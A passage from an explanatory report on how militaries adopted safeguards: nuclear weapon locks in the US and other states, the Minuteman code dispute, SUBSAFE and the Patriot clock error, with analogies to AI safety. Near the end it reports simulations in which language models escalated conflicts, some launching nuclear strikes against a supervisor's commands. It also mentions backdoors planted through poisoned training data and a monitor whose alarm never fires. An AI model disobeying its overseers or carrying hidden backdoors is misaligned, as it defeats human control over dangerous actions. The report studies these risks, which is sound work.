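Fear that American commanders might use the weapons without authorization also played some part. Wiesner's third objective mentions "our own" forces as well as allied ones. The committee wanted the army to move some weapons back from the front line, because a commander about to be overrun might fire them without asking. General Horace Wade, who served under Power at SAC, later said he used to worry that Power was not stable and had the ability to launch the force.

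The scope of NSAM 160 is the best evidence of what worried Kennedy most. If he had mainly feared American generals, he would have begun with Power's bombers and missiles, which the order did not cover. The order did cover American forces in Europe, which shows some concern about them, but the commentary that OpEdNews reprints suggests that Kennedy may have rejected the narrowest option because it seemed unfair to single out the allies. His priorities were therefore most likely allied seizure and disturbed individuals first, American field commanders in Europe second, and SAC last.

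### Slow progress in Europe

The government started installing PALs quickly, and some were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none. Turkey controlled these missiles, while the United States controlled their warheads. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. A lock would have been a less drastic way to enforce the same rule. In March 1963, the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the NATO locks the highest priority available.

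The urgency did not last. In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, then learned that many tactical nuclear weapons (short-range battlefield weapons) still lacked PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of them. The inspectors of 1960 had worried about almost exactly this danger. The government took another two years to finish fitting the locks. If NSAM 160 covered these weapons, as the commanders' interest in them suggests, the work ended about twelve years after the AEC's target date of August 1964.

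Some of the locks were also primitive. Wiesner had proposed mechanical combination locks for certain bombs until engineers developed something better. In 1981, nineteen years later, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, according to the Columbia University history. The order got locks onto weapons, but neither the armed forces nor the AEC treated replacing the weakest ones as urgent.

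Weapons based in the United States got coded controls later still. By the early 1970s officials had begun to take the danger from insiders seriously, and by 1976 or 1977 they had put coded controls on bombers and long-range missiles. Some of these are coded switches outside the warhead that prevent its release or launch. When a B-1 bomber is on alert, for example, the ground crew unlocks the PALs before take-off, but the aircrew cannot use the weapons until they receive another code.

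### The Navy exception

The Navy did not use PALs on its weapons at sea. The Columbia University history gives three reasons: an enemy is unlikely to capture a warship's weapons, no foreigners have custody of them, and communication with a submarine is difficult. The Navy activated locks only when it brought certain weapons ashore, such as nuclear depth charges. On submarines it relied on a launch procedure that required several keys, announcements over the loudspeakers and the participation of most of the crew.

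The first two reasons answer concerns about theft and allied seizure well, but they apply to SAC as well as the Navy. A missile silo in the American Midwest also has no foreign custodians and is hard to capture, yet the Air Force put working codes on its silos in 1977. The two reasons also do not address the danger from insiders. A procedure that needs most of the crew guards well against one disturbed officer, but less well against a captain who persuades the crew that a false order is real.

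Communication is a better reason, though its strength depends on the radio system. Extremely low frequency radio, the slowest system that the United States used or considered for emergency orders, carries about one bit per minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so sending it would take about 40 minutes, which could be far too long in a nuclear war. Very low frequency radio works at the speed of a slow teletype and would need only seconds. A submarine must receive an order before it can lawfully fire, and the same message could carry the code. The remaining risk is that an enemy destroys the few places that hold the codes while someone with authority to order a strike survives. This matters more for submarines than for other forces, since their purpose is to retaliate after an attack on the United States.

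None of this would explain a lack of PALs on aircraft carriers, which can communicate more easily than a submerged submarine. The option Kennedy chose in 1962 explicitly included carrier aircraft in European waters. If the Navy's weapons at sea had no PALs, that part of the order either never took effect or later lapsed.

The Columbia University history describes a coded control that the Navy had recently added to its submarines, apparently similar to the coded switches on bombers. It also lists a 1997 submarine force newsletter about plans for such controls. This evidence is second-hand, and it concerns control over the launch rather than a PAL inside each warhead. If it is correct, coded control was possible on submarines despite poor communication. The Navy accepted it only after the Cold War, when a failed launch was less of a worry.

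### The Minuteman code

The sharpest dispute about American nuclear locks concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos from 1962. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, told Bruce Blair in January 2004 that he had personally seen to the installation of locks on the missile and considered them essential. Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*), replied that the locks were there but that everyone knew the combination.

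Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that SAC had quietly set the lock code to eight zeros. Under the launch checklist, crews had to check that nobody had dialled in other digits by mistake. In Blair's view, SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about the lock interfering with a wartime order. He wrote that McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" to hear of it.

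The Air Force denied the story in a document it prepared for Congress in 2014. It wrote that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman (quoted in Blair 2015). It also told Congress that crews in the 1970s had to receive a code before they could launch.

Blair answered by citing Air Force manuals. The edition in force in June 1973 required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That wording does not rule out crews entering a real code in a war, but Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering one. A crew member only had to turn a switch. The checklists first mention an unlock code in a March 1978 revision, after SAC had installed new panels that needed a code from higher command.

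SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, is more important evidence than anyone's memory of the digits. It says SAC needed to end the launch centre's ability to launch independently by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre. So until then the code had been in the same bunker as the crew. Even if the digits had been random, the two officers could have unlocked their missiles without anything from outside.

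The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. No crew has fired a Minuteman in war, so arguably nobody ever used the code for that purpose, and crews did have to receive a code in the late 1970s. But neither fact contradicts Blair's main claim. His account is weaker on whether the zeros disabled a lock that the government had decided to use. In August 1963 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off the decision on PALs for the missile until a feasibility study was ready. McNamara was wrong about how his own missiles worked, perhaps because SAC defied him or perhaps because he remembered a plan as something that had been carried out.

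SAC adopted a working lock in 1977, once the lock helped it do something it already wanted. Blair had campaigned for working codes after he left the Air Force, and his 2004 article mentions a paper on nuclear terrorism that he co-wrote that year, but his 2015 account gives a more mundane explanation for the change. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift. That would break the two-man rule, which required two people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons, and the lock would compensate for the lack of a second person watching.

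A safeguard can therefore be installed and do nothing. An inspector at a Minuteman bunker in 1973 would have found a panel with eight code switches and could have reported that the missiles had locks. To learn whether the locks restrained anyone, the inspector would have had to ask who knew the code. Similarly, software that monitors an AI system gives no protection if its operators set the alarm threshold so high that the alarm never sounds.

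### Who asked, who paid and who could check

No customer, insurer or court demanded permissive action links (PALs), so they count as unprompted adoption. The pressure for them came from inside the state, from weapons scientists, the congressional committee and the White House. The case still lends little support to the argument from command, because the services that would use the locks opposed them. In terms of the adoption rule, the services accepted locks once these added military value by allowing them to disperse weapons in Europe or run silos with fewer people.

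The locks cost little money, but they did reduce the armed forces' readiness, by an amount that depended on where the codes were held. The Columbia University history reports that PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, but not to the commanders of individual weapons. A unit cut off from everyone above it therefore cannot fire, as the Joint Chiefs had feared. SAC avoided this restriction on the Minuteman until 1977, and the Navy avoided it at sea for longer.

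The military services would have shared fully in the harm of a failure. An unauthorised nuclear strike in Europe could have started a war that killed the American troops there and then millions of people at home. The services still resisted the locks because they judged the weapons safe enough already, and no unauthorised launch had taken place to prove them wrong.

Congress had an unusual right to check on the Pentagon's nuclear work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Pentagon to keep the Joint Committee fully informed about that work, as James Ramey explains in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. The committee thought this included decisions still under discussion, but the Pentagon's procedures provided for reports only on "significant" matters. A history of nuclear custody published by the Nautilus Institute calls its chapter on the committee "Watch Dog". The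 president could also ask questions, and in November 1963 Kennedy requested a summary of the procedures for permissive links (Kennedy 1963).

These powers worked best when someone checked in person. The inspectors of 1960 learned more about custody from one sentry than from years of official assurances. Schlesinger learned of the missing locks only because of a war between allies. Written rules were also a poor guide to practice in the silos. Blair writes that Minuteman crews had always slept on duty, in breach of the two-man rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. By his account, McNamara, who ran the Pentagon for seven years, first heard about the zeros from a former junior officer more than three decades after leaving.

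## Nuclear weapon locks in other states, and the proposal for an AI equivalent

The United States first put coded locks on its nuclear weapons because Congress worried about the ones in allied hands. Most other nuclear states did not share their weapons with allies, and their legislatures had little say. *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe, 2006) reports that no country had acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate, and that even in democracies, parliaments knew very little about the decision. These states are therefore a better test of what a weapons program does without outside pressure, although there is much less evidence about them.

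### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver distinguishes two ways of controlling an arsenal. Under assertive control, political leaders can physically prevent a launch, for example by holding the codes or storing warheads away from the missiles. Under delegative control, commanders have weapons they could fire by themselves, and leaders trust them to wait for an order. Assertive control serves the "never" half of the always/never problem, while delegative control serves the "always" half, because a commander can still retaliate after an attack has killed the country's leaders. In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver reasons largely from general principles because reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce.

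Slocombe, a former senior Pentagon official, writes that in every case where anything is known, only the most senior political leaders can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But states differ in whether a commander who broke that rule could fire the weapons anyway.

States also differ in when they give commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons. Narang argues in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* that every state does so at some point, and that a state may control one part of its force more tightly than another. If a government hands over usable weapons in peacetime instead of waiting until late in a crisis, it relies on its officers' obedience every day rather than only briefly.

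### Britain

Britain is the best-documented case outside the United States, and its armed forces rejected locks. In 1966 Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended PALs to the defence secretary. HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a copy of a 2007 BBC report, quotes the advice that the government needed to be certain of "some form of 'ironclad' control". The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders. Neither the Navy nor the Royal Air Force (RAF) fitted the locks. In both countries a scientist wanted locks and the services objected, but in Britain nobody with power over the services insisted on them.

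The RAF's nuclear bombs had very simple controls. *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a BBC report on how to arm one. A person opened a panel with a thumbnail or a coin, set the size of the explosion with an Allen key, and turned a bicycle lock key through 90 degrees. Arming the bomb required no code and no second person. Schneier, a security expert, adds that most of the security was procedural, so the simple key does not show that anyone could have walked up to a bomb and used it. According to the BBC, the RAF kept these bombs until 1998.

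Britain's nuclear weapons are now all on submarines, which also have no PALs. Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later managed nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) how a launch order reaches them. Only the prime minister, or a deputy named in a crisis, can order a launch. Two cleared operators handle the message at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, check and decode it with separate sets of equipment. These steps protect well against a forged order, but they would not physically stop a crew from launching without any order, because the submarine carries all the information needed to fire.

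Gower attributes Britain's lack of PALs to its "last resort" policy. Each new prime minister writes a sealed letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The captain may open it only after a long process to establish that this has happened. If the submarine needed a code from London, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying London. The prime minister could seal the code in the submarine's safe, but a captain willing to break the rules could get to it, just as Minuteman crews had access to their code before 1977.

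The last-resort policy is a good reason not to put PALs on submarines, but it does not explain why the RAF's bombs had none, since they were at airbases where officials could have delivered a code. The British services' confidence in their own officers seems a more likely explanation. Like the American services, they would have been harmed by an unauthorised launch themselves, but they turned down locks because they thought such a launch very unlikely.

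Outsiders had little way to judge whether that confidence was justified. Gower writes that every detail of the current command arrangements was classified until the government helped with a BBC radio programme in 2008, and that the main policy documents will probably never be public. But Britain has accepted a large loss of readiness without any lock. Its submarines used to be ready to launch at short notice and now normally need several days.

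The lack of codes also has a political use. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* mentions it while rejecting the claim that the United States, which makes the missiles, could stop Britain from firing them. A state that buys weapons abroad has an extra reason to distrust locks, because the supplier might know how to keep the weapons locked.

### France and the Soviet Union

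The evidence that France has locks is weaker. WSWS (2007), a socialist news site that covered the same BBC investigation, reported that the United States, Russia and France all had systems to stop a rogue individual from launching a nuclear strike, and that Britain was the only nuclear power without one. The comparison leaves out China, India, Pakistan and Israel, so it does not show that Britain was the only one. The article also states that every American nuclear bomb had a PAL, even though the US Navy did not use PALs at sea. France may well have coded locks, but the article does not show what kind they are or who holds the codes.

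France's use of separate guards is better established. A special unit of the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, has guarded French nuclear weapons since the 1960s. It is outside the ordinary chain of command of the units that would fire them. France had a strong reason to want separate guards. In April 1961, retired generals seized power in Algiers while a nuclear device was awaiting a test in the Algerian desert. The government exploded the device during the revolt, and historians still disagree about whether it hurried the test to keep the device from the generals.

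The Soviet Union also relied on separate custody at first. A special organisation kept many of its warheads apart from the units that would use them, and the Communist Party placed political officers throughout the armed forces. Submarines were an exception. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the submarine B-59 surface while it was carrying a nuclear torpedo without a coded lock. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though veterans disagree about how close he came to firing. Specialists have since described coded blocks on Soviet strategic missiles, controlled by the General Staff in Moscow, but their accounts rely heavily on the memories of former officers, so the dates and details are uncertain.

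Soviet leaders also worried about the "always" half of the problem. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, published in 2021 by the US National Security Commission on AI, cites public reports that Russia once installed a "dead hand" system to automate the authorisation of a nuclear launch. The commission notes that leaders might delegate launch authority to a machine because they trust it more than they trust people to carry out orders. Distrust of subordinates can therefore lead a state to remove people from the launch decision, as well as to lock their weapons.

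### China, India and Pakistan

By most outside accounts, China has long kept most of its warheads away from its missiles in peacetime. A unit that has a missile but no warhead cannot launch a nuclear attack, even if it knows the codes. The Communist Party's control of the armed forces adds political supervision. It is not publicly known whether Chinese warheads also have coded locks. Separate storage does not work for a submarine patrolling with nuclear missiles or for a missile that must launch within minutes, so locks become more useful as China raises the readiness of its force.

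India set up a strongly assertive system. Civilian scientists kept the nuclear cores while the armed forces kept the aircraft and missiles, so neither could use a weapon without the other. This slows retaliation, which India accepted for its land-based weapons. Missile submarines make the separation harder to maintain, as they do for China. Reports that India has its own coded locks are hard to confirm.

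Pakistan gives its army the main responsibility for nuclear weapons. Its officials have said they store the weapons in parts and use coded locks of their own design, but no independent inspector has publicly confirmed this. If the locks work as described, they protect against a thief or a disobedient junior officer, but they give a civilian prime minister little protection against the army's leaders.

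### Does fear of a coup predict locks?

If leaders adopt locks because they fear their own officers, we would expect to find locks in states with a history of coups and mutinies but not in other states. The table compares this prediction with the record.

| State | Coup or mutiny in the nuclear era | Coded locks | Other main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Documented, with exceptions | Two-person rule |
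| Britain | None | Documented absence | Two-person handling, sealed letters |
| France | Army revolt, 1961 | Reported | Separate guards |
| Soviet Union | Attempted coup, 1991 | Reported | Separate custody, Party supervision |
| China | Alleged military plot, 1971 | Unknown | Separate storage, Party supervision |
| India | None | Unclear | Civilian custody of nuclear cores |
| Pakistan | Coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999 | Claimed by officials | Storage in parts, army supervision |

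Britain, France and Pakistan broadly fit the prediction. The United States does not, because it adopted locks despite having no serious risk of a coup. India is ambiguous. It has never had a coup, but its early leaders organised the army to make one difficult, and their successors kept the weapons out of military hands. There are few cases, and the column on locks is most uncertain for the states where coups seem most likely.

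Fear of a coup predicts assertive control better than it predicts locks. A leader who distrusts the army can store warheads elsewhere, appoint separate guards or leave the nuclear cores with scientists, and any of these may be simpler than building a lock. Locks become attractive once a state wants its weapons both assembled and under central control. They similarly became attractive to the US Air Force when they allowed it to run its missile silos with fewer people.

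Locks also fail against a coup by senior officials. In August 1991, coup plotters including the Soviet defence minister isolated President Gorbachev in his holiday villa and cut his communications. Assertive control had given a few people power over the arsenal, so the plotters only had to reach those people. An AI system that obeys only the most senior authority would raise the same problem.

Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, uses three factors together to explain how states control their nuclear weapons: whether a nearby enemy has stronger conventional forces, how severe the domestic threats to the regime are, and how autonomous the military is. He tests this explanation on India, Pakistan and Britain, partly through interviews with political and military elites. Together, the factors explain Pakistan's case, where they favor different arrangements.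 The threat of coups gives its rulers a reason to hold on to the weapons, but India's larger army gives them a reason to let commanders act fast, and the Pakistani army is strong enough to run the arsenal itself.

### Sharing the locks with rivals

A state without domestic pressure for a safeguard might still get the safeguard from a rival. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archival documents and interviews with nuclear experts to examine when this happens. He compared four cases in which the United States had reason to help another state with nuclear safety and security technology such as PALs. It shared the technology in two cases and withheld it in two.

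| Recipient | Period | Result | Technology and contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Shared | Simple locks, so the basic idea was enough |
| China | 1990–99 | Withheld | Complex technology, little earlier contact |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Withheld | Complex technology, little earlier contact |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Shared | Complex technology, long contact between experts |

Ding argues that simple and complex devices spread in different ways. The first PALs were little more than combination locks, so a competent Soviet engineer who heard about the idea could design one without American drawings. John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech in December 1962. Later PALs were part of the weapon's electronics. Fitting one takes know-how that engineers acquire by working on such systems and cannot easily write down. The two sides may also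 have to discuss details of the recipient's warheads, which they will do only if they have built trust through years of contact.

Recipients had fears too, because a lock from a foreign government could contain a hidden way to disable or locate the weapon. Pakistani officials worried that American devices would include a "kill switch". A recipient that builds its own lock from a general description avoids this danger, which is another reason simple devices spread more easily.

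Politics could explain some of the same results. American and Russian scientists worked together when their governments wanted to cooperate on securing weapons left over from the Cold War. American and Chinese laboratories had also begun exchanges by the mid-1990s, but these ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. Helping Pakistan raised a legal problem that helping Russia did not, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. With four cases and a single supplier, the effect of contact between engineers is hard to separate from the effect of relations between their governments. The study also explains American decisions to share better than it explains what the recipients then installed.

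RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a further reason for withholding PALs from Pakistan: American policymakers feared that Pakistan would respond to better control by keeping its weapons at higher readiness, a form of risk compensation. In an invented example, a state keeps 10 weapons assembled, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of unauthorised use. Locks cut that chance by three-quarters, but the army then feels safe enough to keep 60 assembled. The total yearly risk rises from about 10 in 10,000 to about 15 in 10,000.

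The contact that Ding considers necessary has weakened between the United States and China. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford program that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as protecting nuclear material from terrorists. The program built on long relationships between scientists. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on the subject. NTI and two Chinese organisations still held an unofficial meeting of experts outside Beijing in July 2026. Such meetings maintain some relationships, but they involve far less cooperation than engineers would need to work together on a weapon's electronics.

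### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, a member of the US National Security Commission on AI, proposed looking for an AI equivalent of the PAL that the United States could share even with its rivals. Sharing a safeguard with Russia or China would go much further than most of his work on cooperation, which concerned friendly countries. The podcast Eye on AI (2020), for example, summarises his group's recommendations for a working group of several countries to make their AI systems work together.

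The commission included a version of the idea in its 2021 report. It recommended that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy fund research on features that stop unauthorised people from using an AI weapon or reprogramming it by changing important settings. If appropriate, the United States could share these features with Russia and China to prevent the spread of such weapons or the loss of control over them. A simple version might encrypt a drone's software so that the drone would not start until a headquarters sent the decryption key.

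In an endnote, NSCAI said it was unsure whether any technology could reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation by an AI system without also making the system much better at fighting. It compared the idea to the United States sharing PALs with the Soviet Union, which it dated to the 1970s, a decade later than Ding does. It wanted to judge any AI equivalent case by case.

The commission also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", which the United States, Russia and China could agree to build into their systems. In certain situations, a tripwire would block automatic escalation of a conflict until a person intervened. This is closer to alignment than a coded lock, because it restrains the system while an authorised user is running it. It would also reduce readiness more than a lock would, since a force that waits for a person gives an enemy with faster systems more time.

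Since 2025 the discussion has moved away from sharing devices. The RAND commentary accepts the PAL precedent but argues that technical cooperation could also help China build more capable AI. It favors exchanging methods of managing risk and reporting incidents. China's three existing AI regulations all require some form of incident reporting, so the United States might learn from China's experience. The commentary acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

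*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats military AI safety as an unsolved research problem. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that neither diplomacy nor current technical methods are ready for agreements on military AI. Neither their paper nor the commission's report describes a working AI equivalent of a PAL that one state could give another. Five years after the report, the proposal is still mostly a topic for research and diplomacy.

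### How far the analogy holds

A PAL stops an unauthorised person from using a weapon, whereas alignment concerns what an AI system does by itself after an authorised person has started it. Suppose an officer with the right code orders an AI agent to defend a military network, and the agent breaks into computers in a neutral country because this helps it block an attack. The lock has worked, since the officer was allowed to start the agent, but it doesn't control what the agent does afterwards.

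A lock can still stop an AI system from using what is locked. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play national decision-makers in simulated conflicts. All five models escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. In later simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025), some models launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands. The models in these simulations only had to choose a strike to launch it. The lock on a real weapon would stop a model that didn't have the code, just as it would stop a disobedient officer.

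This protection covers only dangerous actions that designers foresee and can put behind a lock. A lock can stop a model from launching a missile, but not from giving bad advice that could mislead the people who hold the code into launching it themselves. Many military AI systems sort intelligence or recommend targets, so their mistakes would reach the battlefield through authorised people.

A PAL is also easier to inspect than alignment. It is a separate part of a weapon, so an engineer can examine it and check that the weapon stays inert when someone enters wrong codes. Alignment is spread through the many numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so nobody can take it out and test it separately. Retraining the model on new military data might also weaken its alignment without visible signs. An inspector of a lock must also find out who knows the code, as the Minuteman case showed, but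 that question has a definite answer.

Fujimoto and Benz compare this with arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25 missiles that looked the same from outside. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement, but AI has no comparable test that detects harmful behaviour before it happens. Fujimoto and Benz do not think the methods of interpretability research, which studies what a model's internal parts do, are mature enough to provide conclusive evidence. NSCAI likewise called arms control of AI weapons "technically unverifiable" in 2021, although it suggested tamper-resistant records of a weapon's operation that foreign inspectors could spot-check.

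Hidden access is more worrying when a system is hard to inspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that poisoned training data or altered code can plant a backdoor in an AI system, and that the backdoor may stay hidden because large models are opaque. A general who would not accept an American lock on a warhead has even more reason to refuse an American model, however well aligned it seems. Published alignment methods avoid part of this problem, since a state can apply them to its own models. In Ding's terms, the general idea of a training method can spread like the early PALs, but making it work on an advanced military model may take experience that engineers pass on only through long contact.

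For unprompted adoption, the largest difference between PALs and alignment methods is their effect on performance. A PAL does not make a bomb more accurate or powerful, although it can help indirectly by letting commanders spread their weapons out. Some alignment methods improve the system itself. RAND's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. This can make a model safer, but it can equally make the model more useful to an army or more faithful to a ruling party's ideology. Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could likewise help train it to carry them out.

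Armed forces therefore have a reason to adopt alignment methods that they did not have for PALs, and a stronger reason to keep them from rivals. The safeguards most like a PAL, such as tripwires and start-up codes, should be safer to share because they add less to a weapon's power. But they restrict when a commander can use the weapon, which was the American services' main objection to PALs in the 1960s.

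## Submarine safety and Patriot missile software

The dispute over nuclear locks was about who could use a weapon. Militaries ought to need less outside pressure to make weapons reliable, since no commander wants a submarine that floods or an air-defence system that misses. Yet two American programs with this incentive have very different records. After a submarine sank in 1963, the US Navy set up a strict certification program, which it still runs. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed in 1991 because of a software fault that officials already knew about, and in 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft.

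### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. The Navy does not know the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress, describes what the Navy thinks happened.

Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At the submarine's last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Of the joints tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine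 lost propulsion. Compressed air should have forced the water out of the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June it created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE, and in December it issued the criterion for certifying a submarine. One man who joined the work that spring recalls on NavSource, a naval history website, that the staff were under "immense scrutiny and pressure". Some of that came from Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had pushed for locks on nuclear weapons, heard testimony from the Navy on four days in 1963 and 1964. But the Navy had limited diving depths before the first hearing, and it wrote the new requirements itself.

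### How the Navy certifies a submarine

According to *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013), SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of the hull and to maintain the equipment the crew would need to recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy identifies the structures and systems that matter for flooding and recovery, and certifies their design, materials, construction and testing.

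Certification depends on written records, which the Navy calls objective quality evidence. They include weld forms, test results and any permission to depart from the requirements, and workers sign to confirm that they followed the rules. The Navy will not certify a part without these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan puts it. Reviewers who did not do the work check the records. Auditors inspect a sample of the work on each submarine and visit shipyards, engineering offices and headquarters to see whether the procedures there are sound.

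Three offices take part in the decision to certify. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and approves any exceptions, and a safety office runs the audits. Before sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until its concern is resolved. A second review follows the trials. The certifiers are independent of the program manager but not of the Navy, since all three offices belong to the same naval command.

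The Navy controls repairs in the same way. If a mechanic replaces a valve in a certified system, the people who authorise the job, carry it out and test the result must all sign for it. The submarine keeps its certification only if the system is back in a certified condition.

### What the record of losses shows

Sullivan testified that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Between 1963 and his testimony in 2003, it lost only one, USS Scorpion, which was not certified.

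This comparison exaggerates the effect of SUBSAFE. Only three of the 16 submarines sank after the Second World War, and SUBSAFE does not address the causes of two of those losses, which were battery explosions in 1949 and a collision in 1958. At the post-war rate of one loss every six years, the Navy would have expected six or seven losses in the next 40 years, rather than 13. It also replaced its older diesel submarines with nuclear ones during this period. A single loss in 40 years is still a very good record, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to SUBSAFE.

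Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Five years after the loss of Thresher, the Navy was still using a submarine whose full safety work it had deferred, which shows that it put readiness first in at least one case. Scorpion was uncertified, so its loss does not count against certification. The loss also does not show what happens to submarines without certification, because the cause is unknown and Sullivan said that the evidence pointed to reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

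Standards slipped again in the 1980s. Audits found discrepancies, and several certified components failed or caused incidents. A senior review group concluded that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had made the safety office an independent organisation in 1985, and it tightened discipline after the review. It made these changes without first losing another submarine, although the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. In a later lecture, reported by Naval Sea Systems Command, Sullivan warned that complacency leads to the next tragedy. Each year, staff who work on submarines listen to a recording of a hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened.

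All this takes shipyard time and staff and causes delays, though Sullivan gave no total in dollars. The Navy has good reasons to accept that. A submarine that floods can take its whole crew, a reactor and a scarce warship with it, so the program's own loss in the adoption rule is very large. Decision-makers may also share the danger, because many designers and senior managers go on sea trials. A watertight hull also helps the submarine do its job. Sullivan argued that sailors can concentrate on their mission only if they trust their boat.

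### The timing error at Dhahran

The Army designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe and expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews ran it for days in fixed positions to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how these conditions exposed a fault in the software.

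When the Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and searched only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed that it was a Scud. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and converted to seconds. Binary numbers cannot express a tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express a third exactly, and the computer had only 24 bits to store the result, so each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

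In 100 hours there are 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second. The total error after that time was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

At the missile speed that GAO's figures imply, about 2,000 metres per second, this moved the range gate by almost 700 metres.

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
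| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the Patriot system was looking in the wrong place for a Scud and could no longer track it. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that had been running for over 100 hours did not fire at an incoming Scud. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Another 97 people were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

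The Army had known about the problem for two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. On 16 February the office released corrected software. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" without defining the term. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

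Army officials told GAO that the delay occurred because transport was hard to arrange in wartime. In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, Ding (2024) gives more weight to the specialists' mistaken belief that crews would not run the computer for so long without restarting it, which led them not to treat the correction as urgent. His explanation better fits the warning of 21 February, which gave no specific time limit even though sending one would not have required a transport plane. Officials could have calculated the limit from the Israeli data, which showed a 20% shift after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50%, the point at which the system lost its target, after 20 hours.

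The remedy was also quick, since restarting the computer set its clock back to zero and took at most 90 seconds. A restart every eight hours would have taken the battery out of operation for about 0.3% of the time. The Army had good reason to adopt this safeguard, but its officials thought a failure was too unlikely to need one. A restart might not have saved the soldiers, however, since critics dispute how many Scuds the Patriot hit in that war even when it fired.

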